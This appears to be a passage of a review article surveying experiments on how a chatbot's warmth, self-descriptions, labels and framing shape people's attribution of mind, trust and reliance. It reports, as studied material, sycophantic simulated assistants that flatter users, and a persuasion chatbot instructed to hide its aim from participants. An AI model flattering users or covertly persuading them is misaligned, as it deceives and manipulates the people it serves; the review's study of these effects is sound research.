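The features significantly predicted the ratings of only 82 of the 123 people, and even the most influential feature had a detectable effect on under a third of the sample. With 99 ratings per person, the study would have missed many weaker effects, so the rest were not necessarily indifferent, though they were not all strongly swayed.

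People also disagreed about which cues make an AI seem conscious. Kang and colleagues sorted the 82 participants into seven clusters with different rating patterns. Fluent writing made the AI seem more conscious to one cluster and less conscious to another. Unexpected replies, the cue that matters most in the control account, strongly raised ratings in only one cluster. Averaging the ratings of all 82 would hide that some people responded in opposite ways to the same sentence.

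The researchers compared passages from different conversations instead of adding self-reflection to the same passage, so the design is weaker than an experiment. A passage in which an AI reflects on its inner states probably also comes from a conversation about AI consciousness, and that topic alone could raise the ratings. The feature scores also have a problem. Three researchers scored each passage, and the published rule says they settled disagreements only when their scores differed by more than four points. Scores on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by that much, so either the rule contains an error or the researchers never settled a disagreement.

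When a passage reads "I notice something like unease when I consider being switched off", a rater who calls the AI conscious may just be accepting its description of an inner experience, rather than inferring a mind from how it behaves. A useful comparison would be self-reflection without any feeling in it, such as "I was confident in that answer, but step three looks wrong". Current models constantly write remarks like this while working on problems. If these remarks also make a model seem conscious, people are responding to self-monitoring, and ordinary technical work would be enough to trigger the effect. Developers could largely avoid the effect by changing how a model talks about itself if only the remarks about unease produce it.

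### Trust without extra competence

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it is more humanlike. After chatting, each participant received 100 points worth real money and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot then decided how many to give back. The more a participant trusted the chatbot to share, the more points they should have sent.

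People sent nearly the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the plainest one, and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly in the whole sample either. People wrote more messages to the humanlike version, but that version also wrote more, which may have drawn them into longer exchanges.

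Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because perceived competence did. Kadambi's results fit this explanation well. The most competent chatbot scored 2.31 points higher on trust than the least competent one, while warmth added only 0.60 points and cognitive empathy 0.50. Affective empathy, such as sharing someone's sadness, had no detectable effect on trust, although it made the chatbot seem more human.

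In the trust game, the researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points. This is a strong reason to be careful with any partner, however charming, and it may have outweighed the influence of the conversation. The game also measures whether people will bet on the chatbot's generosity, whereas most concern about trust is about people taking its advice. A four-minute conversation about cooking probably told participants little about the chatbot's generosity or the quality of its advice.

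The average could also hide opposite reactions in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike versions made people more eager to use the chatbot again, more engaged, more inclined to see it as a friend and more trusting by their own report. In Japan, the version with the humanlike design but not the extra sociability made people less eager to use it again, less inclined to see it as a friend and less trusting by their own report.

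The researchers offer a cultural explanation. Japanese people may be familiar enough with humanlike machines to have high expectations of them, so a chatbot with a name and emojis but no warmth comes across as fake. Seeger's finding about nonverbal cues would suggest something similar, though it isn't specific to Japan. But writers often cite Japanese traditions that attribute spirits to objects, including funerals for robot dogs, as a reason to expect more anthropomorphism in Japan. A cultural account that can explain both openness to humanlike machines and dislike of them doesn't yet explain much.

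Chance is a serious possible explanation for the country results. Comparing three versions of the chatbot with the plainest one, on six outcomes in six countries, makes 108 comparisons. About five would be significant even if the chatbot's manner had no effect on anyone. The Brazilian results point in the same direction on several outcomes, but they all rely on the same comparison group of about 100 Brazilians who met the plainest chatbot. If that group happened to contain unusually grumpy people, every other version would look good on every outcome. Likewise, the Japanese result depends heavily on about 100 people who met one version. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues label the country results exploratory, but they also use them to argue that rules for AI should differ between cultures. That argument first needs a larger study of Brazil and Japan.

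### Simulated users

These experiments could not randomly assign participants a personality trait, such as anxiety about relationships. It would also be unethical to pair someone in distress with a chatbot designed to flatter them and steer them away from help. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* avoids both problems by having language models play the users as well as the assistants.

Mingxi Yan and colleagues generated 23,400 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Each simulated user began as an ordinary person, and most also received a short description of one of 13 characteristics. The description for attachment anxiety, for example, was of a user who feared being abandoned and looked for reassurance that they mattered to the people close to them. The assistant was neutral, "prosocial" (it encouraged independence and pointed to people in the user's life) or sycophantic (it put the user's comfort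 and approval first). Half the assistants also received five facts about the user, as if they remembered earlier sessions.

A program then labelled every message for whether the writer treated the other party, or themselves, as having a mind. For example, "What do you think?" counts as attributing a mind to the assistant, but "can you tell me the opening hours?" does not. About 34% of user messages treated the assistant or the user as having a mind.

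Attachment anxiety raised this share by 13.4 percentage points on average, more than any other characteristic. Extraversion raised it by 12.1, a lack of meaningful connection by 10.2 and a strong need to understand and predict things by 7.6. The last two correspond to sociality and effectance motivation in the three-factor theory. The assistant's style had little effect. The sycophantic version changed users' attribution by 1.0 point, and the prosocial version did not change it. The assistants had not simply ignored their instructions, since the sycophantic ones attributed a mind to themselves 15.2 points more often than the neutral ones.

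Memory had a small effect of 3.2 points, which came from two of the four models that played users. These simulated users often noticed that the assistant knew something they had not mentioned, and asked how. Asking this counts as treating the assistant as something that knows things, and without such questions the effect fell to 1.8 points. Nobody had told the simulated users that they had talked to this assistant before, so their surprise was reasonable. A person who has used the same chatbot for months might take for granted that it knows their sister's name, or might feel known by it, and a simulation of one short session can't show which.

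The simulation also suggests how a conversation like Blake Lemoine's might develop. Assistants attributed a mind to themselves 10.9 points more often just after a user had attributed one to them, whereas users did so only 2.1 points more often just after an assistant had attributed a mind to itself. Part of the assistants' increase is grammatical, because a question about someone's opinion invites an answer beginning with "I think". But when a user asks a model what it wants, for whatever reason, the model does seem likely to answer as if it wants something.

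These results depend too much on which model plays the user to be read as a large experiment on personality. Describing a user as anxiously attached raised attribution by 24.0 points when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 played the part, but by only 1.6 points when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did. No characteristic had a significant effect with all four models. The difference between the two models comes from how they act out a written description, not from differences between real people.

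The paragraph also partly determines the result. A model told to look for reassurance will ask for it, and some ways of asking count as attributing a mind. When Yan and colleagues excluded messages that asked for the assistant's view, the effect of attachment anxiety fell by about half. The remaining effect was still significant, so those messages don't fully explain it, but it may still result from the model doing what its instructions imply.

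Another problem is that language models learn from text that includes psychology. The idea that lonely people humanise things is well known, and a model asked to play a lonely person could reproduce it even if it were false. Yan and colleagues note that their results agree with the experiments that Epley and colleagues published in 2008. That agreement is not very reassuring, because the loneliness findings have replicated badly and the simulated users may just be repeating the literature.

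Models are also more alike than people are. In *AI models as consciousness attributors*, Kang and Kim (2026) had nine language models rate the 99 passages from Kang's study. Of 270 complete sets of ratings, 268 best matched the same one of the seven human clusters, the one that gave most weight to self-reflection. Most of the ways the South Korean participants judged consciousness had no counterpart among the models. Rating passages is a different task from playing a user, but the result suggests that simulated users may not differ from one another as people do.

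For these reasons, the simulation produces only hypotheses about people, and its authors present it that way. Some of the hypotheses are good. In Bartz's sample, attachment anxiety predicted how human gadgets seemed to people, so some human evidence already points the same way. Researchers could measure attachment anxiety in a few hundred people, randomly assign them a chatbot with or without memory, and examine both what they write and what they say they believe.

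The simulation's weak effect of style is much less promising as a hypothesis about real people, who did respond to a chatbot's manner in the experiments by Kadambi, Telari and Schimmelpfennig. Those experiments used ratings, while the simulation counted expressions, and flattery is not the same as warmth. But Yan and colleagues cite work by Cohen and colleagues, who ran a simulation and a human study in parallel and found that the AI's attributes affected the people much more than the simulated users. Yan and colleagues warn against taking the simulated users' lack of response to sycophancy as evidence that a sycophantic assistant is safe.

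### Seeming human and seeming to feel

Warmth has the best support of any conversational cue for increasing general human-likeness. Three groups of researchers have varied it, alone or with empathy, using different models and participants from different countries, and each found that the warmer version seemed more human. Both kinds of empathy also increase human-likeness, but only one experiment has tested them separately from warmth. Informal writing, irregular timing, a name and a picture have an effect when combined, although an earlier experiment by Cohn and colleagues found that writing "I" instead of "the system" made no difference by itself. People mention conversation flow most often, but the only evidence for its effect is what they report. An experimenter could test it by having a chatbot sometimes lose track of the conversation.

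Attributed experience seems to depend on a chatbot's warmth and on whether it describes its own emotions and inner states. A warm manner leads people to attribute more feelings to a chatbot, as both Telari's emotion ratings and Schimmelpfennig's feelings item show. Beliefs about consciousness are harder to shift, and Schimmelpfennig's warm chatbot, which could not claim emotions, did not shift them. In Kang's study, passages in which the AI described its own emotions and inner states received higher consciousness ratings, while empathy for the user was not linked to higher ratings. Kang's evidence is weaker because the study compared passages and did not change a chatbot's behavior.

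Warmth did not make Schimmelpfennig's chatbot seem more intelligent, though. People judged this single chatbot's capacity for experience separately from its agency, as Gray and colleagues' two dimensions would lead us to expect.

The obvious next experiment would give all participants an equally warm chatbot that mentions its own feelings to only half of them. They would then separately rate its capacity to feel, its capacity to think and whether it is conscious. If both groups rate its capacity to feel equally highly, forbidding chatbots to claim emotions would do little to stop people from attributing emotions to them.

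## Experiments on how an AI system is described to its users

People often hear about chatbots from advertisements, news reports and friends before they use one. Replika, a companion app, advertises a chatbot "who cares", while other companies sell similar technology as office software. Experimenters test whether such descriptions affect how much of a mind people attribute to a system by changing what participants read or watch about it while keeping the system itself the same.

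### Machines, tools or companions

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. One presented the models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools, with a list of uses and tips on writing prompts. In the third, the narrator compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you" and called models "social and intelligent beings". All three videos had the same narrator and the same section on how models learn from data.

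In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of these videos or none. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Chen and colleagues used factor analysis to group the capacities as emotional, cognitive or physiological. People who had watched the companion video rated emotional capacities at 2.15 on average, compared with 1.62 in the other groups, and cognitive capacities at 5.00, compared with 4.47. Every group rated physiological capacities just above the minimum.

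The "emotional" category also includes having thoughts, intentions and free will, some of which belong to agency in Gray and colleagues' scheme. So the companion video affected more than how capable of feeling the models seemed. The average for the whole category still stayed near the bottom of the scale.

Some participants may have been repeating what they had just heard. Chen and colleagues checked for this by leaving out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, and the effect remained. But their instructions asked viewers to base their ratings partly on what they had learned from the video, which came close to asking them to agree with it. The companion video also showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed a box labelled "LLM", so the drawing may have contributed to the effect.

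People who watched the machine video did not see less of a mind in AI than people who watched no video. Emotional ratings had little room to fall, but cognitive ratings had enough room to show a drop. Perhaps people see no conflict between predicting words and knowing things. Five minutes of teaching is also very different from the lasting knowledge of someone who builds these systems.

People who had watched the tool video attributed less of a mind to language models than people who had watched the companion video, but they trusted the models' outputs more (4.77 versus 4.31). Trust in the other two groups fell in between, so it is unclear whether the tool video raised trust or the companion video lowered it. Viewers of the tool video were also more confident than people who saw no video that they could get a model to do what they wanted. They may have trusted the outputs more because they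 had just learned how to get better ones.

### Relying on answers that contradict themselves

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictitious language model whose replies the researchers had prepared. Half the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One reply, for example, stated both that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that the Jamaican government has completely banned diving there.

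The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to language models, but it did not make them rely on Theta more. In every group, people chose Theta's answer about three-quarters of the time. They chose it less often when its reply contradicted itself (62%) than when it didn't (85%), and the gap was widest among people who had watched the machine video (57% versus 87%).

This does not show that the machine video reduced over-reliance. Half the self-contradictory replies gave the right answer, so someone who rejected them all would avoid some mistakes and make others. Across the whole sample, people got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta contradicted itself.

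The machine video had not lowered people's ratings of mind, so the result does not suggest that they became more careful because they saw less of a mind. The video explained that a model chooses among probable words and can produce different responses to the same input. People who know this may take a contradiction more seriously as a sign that the answer is unreliable, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

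People who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, but the link was weak. By a rough calculation from the published coefficient, each extra point on the cognitive scale went with about three more percentage points of agreement. Emotional attributions made no detectable difference. In the first experiment, the companion video had raised cognitive ratings by only about half a point, so even if the link were causal, the video would raise agreement by one or two percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss that. The lack of an overall effect on reliance therefore doesn't rule out a small influence of perceived intelligence.

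### Describing an AI as sentient or autonomous

The companion video described language models as having feelings, understanding and a personality at once. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate two ideas that such descriptions combine, sentience (the capacity to sense and feel) and autonomy (the capacity to govern oneself). In four experiments with 2,702 Americans, they varied the description of Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and searches for information.

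The first experiment varied only whether Corion was described as autonomous, and the second varied only whether it was described as sentient. The last two varied both, so Corion had both traits, one or neither. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on and, when a cool breeze blew in, decided to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the same breeze. Participants in the other conditions read that Corion could not do these things. Everyone also read about a day at work when the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime.

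Describing Corion as autonomous or as sentient raised ratings of its mind, which covered both thinking and feeling. On a scale from 0 to 100, autonomy added about 28 points in the first experiment and sentience added about 45 in the second. Sentience also had the larger effect in an experiment that varied both. This comparison partly reflects the questions, because participants rated whether Corion had feelings after reading that it did. A high score may show only that they had understood the description.

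People seem to fill in what a description leaves out. The autonomous Corion scored about 30 points higher on sentience than the non-autonomous one, although the description did not mention feelings. The sentient Corion likewise scored about 37 points higher on autonomy. These inferences were much weaker in the last two experiments, which specified both capacities. A company that advertises only an AI companion's emotions may therefore also lead customers to think that the companion makes its own choices.

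Pauketat and colleagues then asked about robots and AIs in general, for example whether they deserve respect and whether they may harm future generations. Autonomy and sentience each increased moral concern, but giving Corion both made little difference beyond giving it one. These effects were much smaller than those on perceived mind, which is reasonable, since one fictional assistant is little evidence of how people should treat AI systems in general.

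Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, though only slightly. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where the description didn't specify whether Corion was autonomous. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that those readers may have assumed a sentient Corion was also autonomous and been alarmed by its autonomy. The ratings of autonomy fit this explanation. Neither description had a consistent effect on support for banning advanced AI. Sentience increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.

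Because Corion was fictional, these participants could accept that it enjoyed the breeze without having to decide whether to believe it, as they would accept a talking dog in a film. People would probably be more skeptical of a real company's claim that its assistant has feelings.

### Humanlike wording

Most public writing about AI uses verbs such as "thinks" and "decides" without claiming that a system is sentient. Critics worry that these verbs will mislead people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. They edited the excerpts into two versions with the same content. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

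The 815 participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. Some read about language models and others about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. A separate group of 97 read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to test whether an hour or less of reading could change opinions at all.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and how well they fit no effect. They could therefore find evidence that wording made no difference, rather than just fail to find a difference. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect for 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other. The outcomes included who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors. By contrast, the articles about catastrophe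 made people much more negative about AI's effect on society.

This is good evidence that reading humanlike language once has little effect on these opinions. It is weaker evidence about mind attribution, because participants did not rate whether a language model has beliefs or feelings. The closest measure was a writing task that asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Those who had read the humanlike version did not clearly use more humanlike language, but the evidence for no difference was weak.

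The effect on trust also seems to be small. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people, mostly in South Africa and the UK, to choose between pairs of fictional products such as a tutoring app or an autonomous vehicle. In each pair, one randomly chosen product had a humanlike description and the other did not. When asked which product they would trust for themselves, participants picked the one with the humanlike description 2,544 times and the other 2,441 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

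People did, however, prefer humanlike descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems, perhaps because they expect some judgement from a product that sorts their email or suggests what to buy. They preferred the plainer descriptions of drones in the first study but not in the second. The studies compared so many products and kinds of language that a few differences would have appeared by chance.

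Inie and colleagues also found that plain wording can mislead people. They described an email assistant as "powered by automatic pattern matching" instead of "powered by artificial intelligence". One participant concluded that it wasn't AI and trusted it with their data more than they would trust any AI. The new phrase was more precise, but it left out the words "artificial intelligence", which this participant would have recognised as a warning.

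### Why an explicit claim may matter more than a verb

Someone who reads that a model "decided" to recommend a film can easily take this as a statement about software. The claim that a model truly cares about its users is harder to take that way because it describes what the model is like, not just what it does, so someone who believes it has to change how they think of the model.

The participants had also read humanlike verbs many times before. Anyone who has followed the news since 2022 has read that AI "learns" and "understands", so a few more pages would add little. Hou and colleagues point out that the effect could still build up over years of exposure. An experiment lasting under an hour can't rule this out, especially if participants have already had most of that exposure before they arrive.

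However, the experiments differ in what they measured as well as what they changed. Chen and Pauketat asked about mental capacities, whereas Hou and Inie asked about opinions and trust. In Chen's experiments, even explicit claims about companionship did not increase trust or overall reliance. If Hou and Inie had used the companion video, they too might have found little effect. Explicit claims also make it easier for participants to guess which answer the researcher expects, which could exaggerate the claims' measured effect.

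A direct comparison of explicit claims and mental verbs would use four versions of one article. Two would say that language models have feelings, and two would say that they don't. In each pair, one version would use many verbs like "thinks" and "wants". Participants would rate the models' agency and experience separately. If the verbs raised ratings even when the article denied feelings, writers would have reason to avoid them in factually correct articles too.

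### Labels that identify an AI

Laws on chatbots mostly require disclosure. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. According to MSUToday (2026), Michigan State University's news site, a companion chatbot in New York must tell its users at least every three hours that it is not a person and has no human feelings, and California has a similar law that focuses on minors.

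Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested an EU-style label just before the EU's rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, and another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the conversation. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim of persuading them.

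Without a label, people moved an average of 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. They moved 13.1 points with the label, but only 6.3 with both the label and the instructions. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. People had noticed the label, since almost 98% remembered it afterwards.

The label probably failed because nearly everyone (at least 98% in every group) already knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. The instructions, by contrast, revealed what the chatbot was meant to make them believe. This fits the idea that descriptions matter when they change what people know about a system. The instructions included a position, a method of persuasion and an order to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't show which of these made people more resistant.

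The experiment provides good evidence about deference but none about mind attribution, and the two could even move in opposite directions. For example, someone who reads that a chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose may resist its arguments but also see it as more scheming. There is also little reason to expect an AI label to stop people from attributing a mind to a chatbot, since most of Schimmelpfennig's participants knew they were talking to one and still rated it as at least somewhat conscious.

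Labels should matter more where people might otherwise take a chatbot for a human, as in some customer service chats. But an introduction may influence people even when they don't believe it. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves to a chatbot that the researchers introduced as human, including when they knew it wasn't. This is weak evidence, because there were only 22 participants and they may have been trying to do what the researchers seemed to expect.

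### Repeated reminders

New York's reminder goes further than an AI label because it also denies that the companion has human emotions. Explicitly denying that Corion was sentient greatly lowered ratings of its mind. But the people who read about Corion had no other evidence about it, while someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year has much experience that seems to contradict the reminder.

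A user may also accept the reminder without feeling any differently. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness" in which people know that a chatbot can't truly care for them and still feel connected to it. One Replika user wrote that they knew the companion was an AI but that "she does genuinely make me happy". Reminding this user that Replika is an app would not correct a mistaken belief, because they already know they are talking to an AI.

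Researchers disagree about whether to keep reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* argues that one disclosure may not prevent attachment and suggests reminders during emotional conversations. Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media and technology researcher at Michigan State University, worries that reminders could do harm. In the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee article *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, she argues that people confide in chatbots because they know chatbots aren't human and won't judge or tease them, so a reminder could encourage people to reveal more and become more attached. It could also distress people who get comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human, and an emotional conversation would be the worst time to upset them.

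Both sides are reasoning from related findings, because no published experiment seems to have randomly assigned users of companion chatbots to receive regular reminders or none, then measured how much of a mind they attribute to the chatbot. Such an experiment would need to last for weeks, since people may stop noticing a message that appears every three hours. It should also record distress, because a reminder could lower mind attribution and still leave users worse off.

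### Making the replies less humanlike

Developers can change the chatbot's replies instead of adding a warning. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) collects proposals for doing this. For example, Abercrombie and colleagues suggested replacing "I" with "language models" and mentioning the training data, but did not test how this affected people. Cohn and colleagues tested a version without "I" and found no effect on anthropomorphism.

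Experiments by Schimmelpfennig and Kadambi showed that removing warmth works better, at least for reducing how human a chatbot seems. But Telari's factual chatbot scored about the same as the default one, so developers may gain little by making a fairly neutral chatbot colder. They may gain more by making an affectionate companion colder, but they may also lose customers.

A different approach is to show people something that only a machine would do. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) explores giving several answers to the same question at once to show users how much a model's answers vary. Chen's results suggest that visible disagreement between the answers could make people more cautious about relying on them. The effect on mind attribution is harder to predict. Giving several replies at once should make the chatbot seem more like a machine, since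 no human can write that way, but people in Waytz's experiments saw slightly more of a mind in machines that behaved unpredictably.

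## Experiments on trust and deference

When Chen and colleagues presented language models as companions, viewers attributed more of a mind to the models but did not follow the models' answers more often. One possible explanation is that people defer to a system because it seems intelligent, not because it seems to have feelings.

### Nine changed answers

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices really came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control how good the advice was.

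The advice conflicted with participants' first answers on 38.57% of questions, or about 15 out of 40. Participants switched on 58.30% of those, about nine times each. Roughly half the switches replaced a wrong answer with a right one and the rest did the reverse, so about half of this deference was over-reliance. Average accuracy barely changed, from 62.70% to 63.08%, because the advice was right about as often as the participants were.

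Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these, such as planning and knowing, made up an intelligence score, and the other ten, such as fear and hope, made up an experience score. People who rated ChatGPT higher on intelligence took more of its advice, while those who rated it higher on experience took less. Calculating roughly from the published coefficient, an intelligence score ten points higher was associated with three percentage points more switching, or about half a switch per person. Consciousness ratings had a correlation of -0.10 with switching, with strong evidence against a positive correlation.

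People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). The link was weaker for trust in its advice on the countries task (0.11), and it disappeared or reversed when they had to decide whether to change an answer. People who said they trusted ChatGPT on the task did switch more (0.58), so stated trust was not meaningless. General trust probably covers more than factual accuracy. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has an inner life may expect it to be kind or discreet without expecting it to know the population of Colombia. Some people also choose high numbers on every scale, which would make the two ratings correlate without affecting any decisions.

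The researchers measured these attributions but did not manipulate them, so the study can't show that attributing intelligence to an AI system causes people to defer to it. Good answers in the past could have led to both, and items used to measure intelligence, such as "knowing", overlap with competence.

The negative link with experience is harder to interpret. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. But participants who often used companion apps such as Replika also saw more consciousness in ChatGPT and took less of its advice, so the link could come from who uses those apps or what they have learned there. Chen's experiment found a similar positive link for cognitive capacities but no detectable link for emotional ones, so the result for intelligence has better support. Both experiments used factual questions, and Colombatto and colleagues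 point out that a capacity for emotion might matter more when people want relationship advice.

### A self-driving car called Iris

An older experiment seems to show that people do trust a machine more when it is humanlike. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove a normal car, and another had a car that could steer and control its own speed. The third group had the same self-driving car, but with the name Iris, a female gender and a recorded human voice. In the plain self-driving car, an experimenter explained the features and announced what was about to happen, using nearly the same script as Iris, so the voice did not simply give people more information.

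Near the end, another driver pulled out and caused an almost unavoidable crash with the participant's car. The researchers measured the change in each participant's heart rate and had students rate from the videos how startled the participant looked. Iris's drivers stayed calmer than drivers of the plain self-driving car, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation on the combined measure. They also blamed their car less for the crash, but did not report significantly more trust.

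Stated trust did not match behaviour in this study either, but the mismatch was reversed. Iris's drivers reacted more calmly without reliably reporting more trust, while people in the ChatGPT study who attributed consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust but did not act on it.

Staying calm in a crash is different from deferring to a car, though, and no one had to choose between Iris's judgement and their own. The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road is closer to a measure of reliance, and it was almost the same in both self-driving cars, at under 3%. With so little looking away in either car, the measure could easily have missed a difference. A pleasant voice might also soothe people without changing their opinion of the car's driving.

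Waytz and colleagues measured mind attribution with four questions about how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate events and plan a route. Iris scored 7.30 out of 10 and the plain self-driving car 5.86. But a good self-driving car has to sense, anticipate and plan, so drivers could give high scores simply because they thought the car worked well. None of the questions was about pleasure, fear or any other emotion.

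The researchers also found that these ratings statistically explained the differences in trust between the three cars. Much of that result could come from the normal car, which scored only 2.63. A car that drives itself will seem smarter and more capable of driving than one that doesn't, regardless of its name.

### Trust after errors

A humanlike adviser may also keep people's trust for longer once it starts making mistakes. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human agent, and gradually made the advice less reliable. Trust in the more humanlike advisers fell less, especially when uncertainty was greater. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, the differences between them largely disappeared. So what an adviser does after an error may matter more than what it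 looks like, which is relevant to chatbots because they can apologise fluently without having a face.

Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) tried to replicate the effect in a different setting, with less success. In *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They first guessed alone, then saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and then made a final choice. The recommendations were always right at first and always wrong by the end. Trust fell in different ways for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was more resilient for any of them.

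Advice that is always wrong is an extreme case, and any protection a friendly face gives against losing trust may end before advice gets that bad. The replication was also small, so it could have missed a modest effect. Both projects varied the adviser's appearance, and their main results concern trust, not how much of a mind people attributed to the adviser. They therefore can't show whether people forgave an error because they thought the adviser meant well, or because they expect humans to make mistakes and computers to be consistent.

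### What a mediation analysis can establish

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, measured perceived human-likeness and trust separately. They had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings, and randomly assigned each person to one of eight versions of the chatbot. Each version had a photo of a person or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot number, and a friendly or machine-like writing style.

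The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised it by about 0.20, a borderline result, and the name made no difference. None of the three detectably affected trust in the chatbot's competence ("cognitive" trust) or goodwill ("affective" trust).

Even so, the paper's abstract states that anthropomorphism indirectly reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. This conclusion comes from a mediation analysis, which breaks a possible effect into steps. The researchers estimated how strongly perceived human-likeness predicted trust and how strongly trust predicted perceived risk, then multiplied the two estimates to get the indirect effect. People who found the chatbot more human trusted it more, and people who trusted its competence more saw less risk in following its advice.

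But random assignment does not support either link, because the analysis compares participants by how human they found the chatbot, not by which version they were assigned. Participants who enjoyed the conversation might rate the chatbot as both more human and more trustworthy, even if neither opinion affected the other. The data would then show the same links, even though making the chatbot more human would not increase trust.

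The simple correlation between human-likeness and perceived risk was slightly positive (0.10), so people who found the chatbot more human tended to think its advice a little riskier. Affective trust did not reduce perceived risk in the fuller models. The abstract's statement is therefore true of at most one path among several, and a reader could easily take it to mean that a more humanlike chatbot makes its advice seem safer overall.

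Reani and colleagues interpret the missing effect on trust as a sign that cues affect trust through people's perceptions. They could be right, because the cues were weak. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation between human-likeness and affective trust (0.59) were causal, the style would raise that trust by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, an experiment of this size would miss an effect that small more often than not, so the result neither establishes the causal path nor rules it out. The result also does not bear directly on deference, because participants rated the risk of an investment but did not have to make one.

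### More functions on a Reddit page

A designer can also try to make an assistant look more capable rather than more human. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) added an AI assistant to a Reddit page about COVID-19 vaccines and showed it to 270 American Reddit users. The assistant only summarised the post for some users, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked the facts. Half of each group saw a short panel explaining why the assistant had produced its output.

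People noticed the extra functions, but the increase in perceived intelligence was small and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Neither the functions nor the explanation reliably changed anthropomorphism or any kind of trust. The explanation seemed to make the assistant look slightly more concerned with users' interests, but this result was not significant after correction either.

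However, participants who thought the assistant was more intelligent also found it more personlike and trusted its ability, integrity and benevolence more. Among those who thought it equally intelligent, participants who found it more personlike rated it higher on benevolence (having their interests in mind) but not on ability or integrity.

This could help explain why people who thought ChatGPT was conscious trusted it more in general without taking more of its advice. Believing that a system cares about you is a reason to confide in it, but little reason to believe the population figures it gives. That belief might have more effect on whether people take advice when the adviser has something to gain, such as a shopping assistant that earns a commission.

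Mao and colleagues state that only the effects of the assigned functions and explanations are causal. The links between ratings come from a single questionnaire. For anthropomorphism, participants rated whether the assistant felt like a person, so the ratings did not separate perceived agency from perceived experience. The average anthropomorphism rating was low, at 2.61 out of 7. The experiment did not test whether participants relied on the assistant.

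### Greetings and confident wording

Experiments that make people choose whether to rely on a system give more direct evidence about deference. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a trivia game in which an AI agent began a reply, for example with "I'm certain it's...", but never revealed its answer. Players therefore had little besides the wording to help them decide whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer later. They gained points for relying on a correct agent and lost points for relying on a wrong one.

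In one version, 50 people played with two agents that expressed the same levels of confidence, but one started half its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings raised ratings of warmth by 33%, competence by 8% and human-likeness by 5% on average, but raised reliance by only 1.7%.

The paper's abstract reports that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent. That figure compares groups of players who formed different impressions of the same agent, so it does not measure the effect of a greeting. Players who were already inclined to rely on the agent may also have rated it more generously afterwards. When Zhou and colleagues considered warmth, competence and human-likeness together, perceived competence had the strongest link with reliance.

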